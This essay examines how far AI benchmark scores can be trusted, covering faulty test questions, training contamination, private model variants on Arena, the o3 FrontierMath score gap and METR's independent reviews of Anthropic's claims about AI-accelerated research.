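A model with a full score can still fail, even on tasks of exactly the same kind. If it solves all 500 tasks in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, by the usual 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. That rate may be fine for suggesting code that a programmer will check, but a system that handles a million requests a day without supervision could fail up to 6,000 times a day.

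A perfect score can also reflect a narrower ability than the test's name suggests. PlanBench asks models to plan sequences of actions, and GPT-5, now an old model, solved all 45 problems in Spanner, one of the benchmark's domains. When researchers scrambled the words in the descriptions but kept the logic, GPT-5 solved 38. LAMA, a conventional planning program that doesn't rely on the meaning of the words, got the same results both times.

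Descriptions of results often widen the claim further. Lynch writes that agents' success rate in "handling real-world tasks" rose from 20% to 77.3%, based on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's tasks are realistic, but they all take place at the command line. Two other benchmarks could also reasonably be called tests of real-world tasks, and their top scores were lower. On OSWorld, where agents use ordinary desktop programs, the top score was 66.3% at about the same time. On the Remote Labor Index, it was in the low single digits a few months earlier.

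Success on hard questions also doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the human experts on GPQA Diamond, but more than a year later, in March 2026, the best model on ClockBench read analog clocks correctly only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A saturated science test is good evidence that models can answer that kind of science question, but a different test is needed to measure whether they can do a scientist's job.

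## How can a benchmark score mislead even when it is reported correctly?

A developer can run a benchmark honestly, publish the exact result and still mislead readers about how good its model is. The test may contain faulty questions, the model may have learned the answers during training, or the developer may have tuned the model for one leaderboard. Any of these can distort a score, even one far below the maximum.

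Stanford HAI's AI Index misstates the share of faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its chapter on technical performance reports "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, but the GSM8K figure probably isn't a percentage.

### The 42% error rate

The number comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which examined nine benchmarks. In each one, a statistical program picked the 50 most suspicious questions, and experts checked them. The researchers report Precision@50, the share of those 50 that the experts confirmed as faulty. This measures how well the program finds faults, but not how common faults are in the whole test, because the program picked only the most suspicious questions. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues explain that the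 measure "focuses on the top-ranked questions" and not on the entire dataset.

The AI Index's chart is also labelled Precision@50, but it includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible because each of the 50 questions counts for 2%. According to the original chart's caption, the number beside each bar is a count of faulty questions, and the Stanford AI Lab describes the numbers the same way in its summary of the study. A count of 42 out of 50 is 84%, which matches the highest precision the researchers report. The AI Index's editors therefore appear to have copied the counts and added percent signs.

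On that reading, the results look like this:

| Benchmark | Questions analysed | Confirmed faulty, of 50 flagged | Precision | Minimum share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU high-school maths | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
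| AIR-Bench (safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

The last column is a minimum because the experts looked at only 50 questions per benchmark. For GSM8K, they found 42 faulty questions, which is 3.2% of the 1,319 in the full test. If 42% had been the correct precision, they would have found 21, or 1.6%.

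The share of faulty questions in GSM8K depends on what counts as a fault. An earlier review labelled 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer in the key, although Truong and colleagues also give the rate as about 5%. Their expert found 16 more, bringing the total to at least 104 (10.4%).

The rate is much higher if it includes grading faults. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had a fault, and about 28 of those were grading faults. The researchers took models' answers from HELM, a public leaderboard whose automatic grader looked for the last number in an answer and compared it with the answer key. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A question counts as faulty even if the grader mishandles only some correct answers, so these figures don't mean that 30% of the grades were wrong. A tester could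 avoid the grading faults by using a better grader on the same questions.

Four months before the AI Index came out, Stanford HAI interpreted the precision figure correctly in *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), where Truong explains that more than eight in ten flagged questions had flaws. But the same article says that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, when the estimate was one in twenty GSM8K questions, and it describes a study of nine benchmarks as a study of thousands.

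### Finding faulty questions

The statistical program needs only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. It starts from an assumption that most leaderboards make without stating it, that a model's average score captures everything the test can reveal about its ability. Truong and colleagues show that the chance of model *i* answering question *j* correctly must then follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

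P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer each question correctly, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. Two questions should be negatively correlated only by chance.

A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern. One MMLU question on econometrics asks what a parsimonious model is, and the answer marked correct is that it "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of what the term means. Models that answer correctly lose the point, and some that answer incorrectly gain it. The program calculates each question's average correlation with all the others and flags the 50 questions with the lowest averages. It uses tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as a sign that a hidden continuous quantity is above or below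 a threshold.

The method can miss serious faults. If the answer key is wrong and every model gives the true answer, all of them are marked wrong, and their scores on that question have no variation to correlate. The method can also flag a good question that correlates poorly with the rest because it tests a different skill. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

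The final decision on whether a question is flawed is a matter of judgement, and a single psychologist reviewed GSM8K. In one problem, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and gets $7,400. The reviewer called this wrong because compounding the loss gives about $9,861, but another reviewer might have called the question ambiguous.

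Some benchmark faults raise the scores of models that misunderstand a prompt. AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, includes a request, written in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that take "bird" literally score better than models that realise it means a woman, because their stories about an actual bird contain no ethnic stereotype.

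Tests for coding agents can also be too lenient, because a broken program can pass if the checks don't cover every case. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a task whose checks never tried numbers with leading zeros. Another task mentioned "stealing" a neural network's weights, which triggered OpenAI's content filter before the model could start. A score on such a task reflects the filter rather than the model's programming ability.

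When models score close together, a small share of faulty questions can substantially change their ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K and second from the top after the earlier review corrected the benchmark.

### Contamination

Contamination, in which a model trains on test questions, can raise a score even if every question and answer is correct. Most benchmarks are public files, and developers collect much of their training text from the web. That text may include a question from the original file, from a paper that quotes it or from a forum where people discuss the answer. Testing can also leak questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who host their own models on Arena can collect every prompt that visitors send to those models.

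Someone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, so researchers also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. How much overlap they find depends on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, but earlier prompts still partly reveal later ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% did if they included close matches.

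Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model was trained on the test questions. They can compare its score on old questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty, or reword the questions and see if the score falls. They can also check whether its wrong answers match errors in the answer key. In one GSM8K problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300, which makes $2,180, but the key has $2,280 because its author added $400 instead of $300. A model that answers $2,280 was probably trained on the key.

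If a model can solve a share *p* of the questions without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random share *c*, its score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). Memorising 10% of the answers would raise a score of 60% to 64%, and a score of 90% to 91%. A four-point increase is enough to change the order of leading models, but it is hard to detect by comparing scores on old and new questions. With 500 of each, the standard error of the difference between scores of 64% and 60% is about three points. A tester would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

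The evidence that contamination occurs is better than the evidence on how much it affects scores. Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking is Broken* that static public datasets "now leak". Stanford HAI writes that contamination "can lead to falsely inflated scores" but doesn't estimate the inflation for any current model. A general estimate would be hard to make while developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests.

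### Training a model for Arena

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, without using any of the test's questions. Singh and colleagues measured this effect by training three copies of a small language model. They gave each copy the same amount of training but took 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples from Arena conversations. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

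| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. That is plausible, but MMLU is a weak check, because practice in answering open-ended requests probably wouldn't teach a model more chemistry or law. The model may really have improved at the sort of request Arena's visitors make. A better check would have used open-ended requests from another source, such as a company's customers.

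The experiment does show that Arena conversations are valuable to a developer, so it matters who gets them. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They estimate that 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. Developers of the 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and developers of the 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

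One cause is that Arena shows some models far more often than others. Individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Unequal exposure doesn't prove favouritism, since new and popular models may need more votes. But the exposure Singh and colleagues observed didn't follow the Arena organisers' earlier proposal to give priority to models with uncertain ratings.

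Arena also retired models without announcing it. Its code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that visitors had almost no chance of seeing. A retired model keeps a rating based on the requests visitors made while it was active, but requests change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulated models' performance varied greatly between tasks, so the effect on Arena's actual ranking may be much smaller.

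### Private variants

Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and then chose which to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of several ratings exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical, because the winner is likely to be the one with the luckiest votes. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

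The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and at about 50 points from testing 20 variants in another. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports that testing 50 identical variants makes a negligible difference, and that the effect is a tenth of the claimed size. It objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants' ratings would differ.

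Both sides can be partly right because they describe different situations. If the variants are identical, the highest rating exceeds their true rating by an average of about 1.5 standard errors with 10 variants and about two with 27. A rating based on 2,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about eight points, so a company with 27 identical variants would gain about 16 points. That is far less than 100, but only 22 points separated first place from fourth among the leading companies in March 2026.

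This lucky gain shrinks as new votes come in. Another 2,000 would halve it, and 18,000 would cut it to a tenth. But if the variants really differ, part of the gain is permanent, because the company has found the version that Arena's visitors like best. The rating then accurately measures their preferences, but a company limited to one version had no such chance to learn what they prefer.

The researchers have a stake in the matter because several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that visitors seldom saw one of Cohere's models. However, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Arena doesn't deny in its published reply that private testing took place.

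In that reply, Arena says that all developers may test several variants, as far as its system allows, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" with fresh votes. It also stresses that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Willison objected that this misses the point, because a company can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scores best. The public could also learn something from the other variants' scores about how reliably the company builds good models.

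### The dispute over Llama 4

A correctly reported score can mislead if it belongs to a different version of the model from the one released. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an Arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version that people could download.

Arena soon said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policy and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a post putting it in 32nd place.

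heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had submitted the model under a name that included "Experimental". But Meta didn't tell readers that the rating might not apply to the model they could download.

A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. The accusation began as online rumours, according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. The Decoder reported that Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called it "simply not true" and said "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to early problems in how outside services ran the model. The drop in rank doesn't support the accusation, because Arena has no fixed test set to train on and the customised version is enough to explain the drop.

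### Audits of benchmark quality

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed the design and documentation of 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices and found large differences in quality. Most did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to repeat.

Such an audit finds different problems from those that Truong and colleagues look for. A benchmark can be very well documented but have a wrong answer key, or have correct answers but report no margins of error. The two are connected, though, because an outsider needs the code to discover that a grader rejects "$7.00".

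*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 by researchers in many fields. It warns that policymakers increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurance about safety. The review included only publications that mainly discuss the limits of benchmarking, so it is a good catalogue of possible problems but can't show how often they occur.

These criticisms come from a fairly small group of people. Anka Reuel, who led *BetterBench*, also co-authored the study by Truong and colleagues. Sanmi Koyejo, one of that study's senior researchers, also co-authored *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The studies use different data and methods, so their findings don't depend on one another, but they reflect a shared view of what makes a good test.

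### Scores and usefulness at work

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. Stanford HAI notes briefly that strong performance "does not always translate to real-world utility", but gives no figure for how well scores predict utility.

Arena is one of the more realistic tests because its visitors ask whatever they like, but these visitors are not typical workers and, as Singh and colleagues note, lean towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or around 2,000 English words, which rules out long contracts and reports. A law firm choosing a model to review contracts would learn little from Arena's ratings.

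Results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, suggest that the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work can be large. In late 2025, agents failed almost all of its projects, while leading models already solved over three-quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so this isn't a direct comparison.

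Benchmark scores can still be useful to employers, because a test can overstate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking would be enough for a company choosing between two models, but not for one deciding whether to hand a job over to AI. To find out how well a benchmark predicts usefulness, researchers would have to give workers a range of models and compare the quality and speed of their work with the models' scores.

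### Proposed remedies

Truong and colleagues want benchmark developers to keep correcting their benchmarks after publication. Their program checks 1,000 questions in about a minute, and a language model can then review the suspicious ones before an expert does. With OpenAI's o1 as the reviewer, they report a precision of 98% on the first 100 GSM8K questions. They have also published the faulty questions they found. According to Stanford HAI, Koyejo called developers' reaction "mixed", since most accept the need for better measurement but hesitate to commit to continual maintenance.

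At Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed five changes, and Arena responded to each at least in part:

| Proposal | Arena's response |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every private variant | Marks a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the company tested more than ten variants at once |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Will state openly that every developer may test several |
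| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Will explain more clearly how it retires models |
| Show uncertain models more often | Is reviewing how it chooses models |
| List all retired models | Will mark them |

The provisional label addresses the part of a private-testing advantage that comes from luck, but a company can avoid the label by testing exactly ten variants. When variants are identical, choosing the best of ten gives about three-quarters of the gain from choosing the best of 27. The label also doesn't address the advantage from choosing among variants that really differ. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company had made. But companies might then test fewer unfinished models on Arena, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing.

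Cheng and colleagues propose a benchmark that works more like a supervised exam. The questions would be secret and change continually, and models would take the test in a secure environment. Organisers would release the results and questions only after a delay. A community of reviewers would run the system, and those with better records would have more influence. The researchers have built a minimal prototype called PeerBench.

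Releasing the questions later would let outsiders check the answer key, which they can't do with tests that stay private. But if the key is wrong, outsiders won't find out until after the scores have appeared in product launches and investors' presentations. The organisers would also have to keep writing new questions, because each released set becomes training material. Even while the questions are secret, a developer could train its model on similar ones, as in the ArenaHard experiment.

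Parts of this approach are already in use, for example in Artificial Analysis's private tests. The full combination of supervision, continual renewal and delayed release was still a prototype when Cheng and colleagues described it in October 2025, and the AI Index presented it as a proposal six months later.

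## Do independent tests confirm what developers report?

Independent tests don't always confirm what developers report, and the gap can be large. In the case the AI Index cites, an outside tester measured about 10% on a benchmark where the developer had announced 25%. But the tester ran a later version of the model, probably with less computing power and on different questions, so the lower score doesn't show that the developer's was false. Such mismatches are hard to avoid because few developers publish enough about their tests for anyone to repeat them.

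### What developers publish about their tests

Nearly every company in the 2025 FMTI published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts behind them. Without these, an outsider can only build a similar test. If the new score is lower, the developer's figure may have been wrong, the outsider may have used the model badly, or the tests may have differed materially. Even an exact repeat would not rule out contamination, because a model trained on test questions would score just as high the second time. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test.

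Results on risks are scarcer and harder to check. Only four companies published risk results at release, and Wan and colleagues found that outsiders could repeat only IBM's tests. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but none published enough for others to reproduce it. Nine companies list the risks they considered, so an outside group could design its own tests for those. But each company chooses its own list and may leave out risks that worry other people.

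The AI Index compares what developers reported for seven prominent models on nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover subjects such as bias, security and truthfulness. Counting the ticks in its two tables gives:

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
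| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 on responsible AI. They may have tested their models in the missing areas anyway. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but seldom report the results on a common set of tests. The AI Index also chose the benchmarks, most of which date from 2024 or earlier. A developer may have good reasons to prefer a newer test of its own, but readers can't use a private test to compare its model with anyone else's.

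Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose two equally good models each win five of ten benchmarks. Each company can publish only the five its model won, and both models will appear to lead. An independent tester who runs all ten will find the models tied, without contradicting any published score.

Independent tests still leave gaps in the evidence on responsible AI. Stanford HAI notes that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. Part of the reason is that some responsible AI qualities, such as fairness, are hard to measure with a single score for all uses. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. Artificial Analysis does test truthfulness, using 6,000 questions and penalising wrong answers but not refusals to answer.

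A 2025 study by Anka Reuel and other researchers found, according to Stanford HAI, that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact is often sparse and getting sparser, while outside researchers examine harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously. Outsiders can do this work because it requires only access to the finished model. They can't measure how much electricity a developer used or find out how it treated its data workers, so on those subjects there is often neither a developer's report to check nor independent data to use instead.

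### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

Chance can't explain the 15-point gap. If OpenAI used the 180 problems available in November 2024, a score of 25% means 45 correct answers. Epoch AI's test in April used 290 problems, so a score of 10% means 29 correct answers. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the gap.

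The change of questions may explain part of the gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, quotes Epoch AI comparing the two sets. The 110 additional problems may have been harder. If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, then in the most extreme case o3 would have solved the same 45 problems as before and none of the new ones, scoring 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. New questions could therefore account for at most 9.5 points of the gap, and something else must account for at least the other 5.5.

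The model itself had changed before release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its own benchmark, described the public version as "a different model" tuned for chat and products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released version more for speed and real-world use than the one it demonstrated in December, so benchmark results might differ.

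According to ARC Prize, every version that customers could choose also had a smaller computing budget than the one it had tested. A larger budget lets a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. For example, a hypothetical model that solves each problem 10% of the time will find at least one correct solution for 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the problems if it gets three independent attempts. In practice the gain is smaller, because some problems are far harder than others and the model has to recognise which of its attempts is right, but a generous budget can more than double a low score without any change in the model.

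OpenAI's 25% figure could therefore be accurate for the December version and still be a poor guide to the product customers received. Epoch AI's later test neither confirmed nor refuted it, because OpenAI had run the original test itself and Epoch AI didn't have the December version. It is fair to criticize OpenAI for advertising a result that buyers could not get from the released model, at least with the settings Epoch AI used.

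### The tester's ties to the developer

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, so Epoch AI was not a complete outsider in this case. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has most of the solutions. Epoch AI may publish results for any company's model but can't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

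Their agreement also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

These ties don't explain the low score for o3, because any advantage from seeing the problems would have raised OpenAI's result. They matter more for comparisons between companies. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's models took the first four places in Epoch AI's updated ranking, ahead of models from xAI and Anthropic. The ranking alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's access to the problems helped.

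To deal with this, Epoch AI set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest an unfair advantage. The check is weak because the set is small. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the 250 others would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. A smaller advantage would probably go unnoticed but could easily change the order of the leading models.

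### One model, two verified scores

An independent tester still has to choose how to run a model, and that choice can change the score by more than the gap between competing models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

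Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, about twice the gap for o3, even though both belong to the same model and ARC Prize verified the 100%. The choice of setup also affects which model appears to be ahead. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79%, nearly nine points above Astra. Astra's 100% would reverse the order, but comparing it with Claude's 79% would be unfair unless someone had also adapted a setup to Claude.

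There are good reasons to publish both kinds of score. A standard setup tests every model the same way, which makes it better for ranking them, although it can still favour a model that happens to work well with its particular tools and instructions. An adapted setup gives a better idea of what a model can do when skilled engineers build software around it. That matters to businesses planning to do the same and to anyone checking whether a model has a dangerous ability. When checking for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it.

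To identify a score, a reader therefore needs to know the name and version of both the model and the benchmark, the computing budget, the tools and the number of attempts. If a developer publishes these details, an outsider who gets a lower score can change them one at a time to find out which is responsible for the difference.

### How often do developers' figures hold up?

The AI Index cites no systematic comparison of developers' scores with independent ones, so its evidence doesn't show how often they differ or how large the gap typically is. Published cases are a poor guide, because a tester who gets 10% when the developer reported 25% is more likely to make news than one who confirms the score.

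The AI Index has the figures for one such comparison but doesn't make it. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified at release, but the top score in its February 2026 ranking was 76.8%. Either that ranking left out Sonnet 4.5, or the model scored lower there than at release. If it scored lower, the drop could be as small as two of the 500 tasks, which would mean little on its own.

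A proper comparison would start with a list of developers' published scores, chosen before anyone knew the retest results. Testers would then try to match each model version and setup, and report every result, whether or not it confirmed the developer's score. If 20 out of 100 scores came out substantially lower, the 95% margin of error for that share would be about eight percentage points either way. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI already run many models on the same tests, so many of the independent scores may already exist. Matching the developers' setups would be harder, because developers rarely publish them.

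Such a study would probably find that developers' scores are a little high on average even if every company is honest, because a company can publish the best of several attempts, as with private variants on Arena. If luck alone moves the score by about one point from run to run, the best of five equally good attempts will be about 1.2 points above the average. An outsider who runs the model once will usually get a lower score. A fair study would have to distinguish this small, predictable drop from gaps caused by a different model or a faulty claim.

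### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some of developers' most important claims are about things no public benchmark can measure. In 2026 Anthropic published two reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed the section in each on AI that speeds up AI research. These reviews show what an outsider can learn from inside a company and how much of that information reaches the public.

The first review, published in May, covered Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was that METR thought an internal survey about how employees used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty people have judging how much AI speeds up their work. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had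 seen some of this evidence through other projects, but says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for the next review. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

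METR published two documents on 5 November. The first estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

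| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The third row matters most for judging how solid the result is. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the result depends considerably on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. METR suggests that Anthropic's figure may be higher than the one for all developers because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

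Outsiders who tested only released models would probably have missed much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores for public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one sudden jump, with Claude Mythos. Scores for models that Anthropic uses internally rule out that pattern, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Some informed outsiders had guessed much lower, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites as having expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

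METR's analysis is independent, but much of its data came from Anthropic's own records, so it is not a fully independent test. It can show whether Anthropic interpreted its figures fairly, but it is weaker evidence that the figures are correct.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding too broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. The finding covered only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score and may be where AI improves fastest.

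### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a leading company trains its models. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it found no obstacle or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of such obstacles, so readers can't check the finding that matters most for predicting what happens next.

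The terms did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission because readers know how far to rely on METR's word.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR describes the redacted material more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw everything might become more confident that AI is speeding up research without getting a much more precise estimate of the speedup.

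Heavy redaction was not typical of METR's work in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to the report's conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject, because knowing what causes fast progress is more commercially valuable than knowing the weaknesses of a monitoring system.

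### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its other November document, METR examines what Anthropic told the public in August. In that month's risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated that message and the statement that Claude wrote most of the code the company added to its products and internal systems.

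The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

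A reader would take the public sentence's "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was safely below that level, when its best estimate was 1.97 and the uncertainty extended well above 2. The sentence may well have been true, and it may even fit METR's November estimate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

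The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't show that METR's review prompted the statement.

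This case is a better example than o3 of what independent review can add. Reviewers found the difference by comparing the public report with the private one, and they needed the company's permission to write about both. Running Claude on a benchmark could not have revealed it.

### What evaluators need

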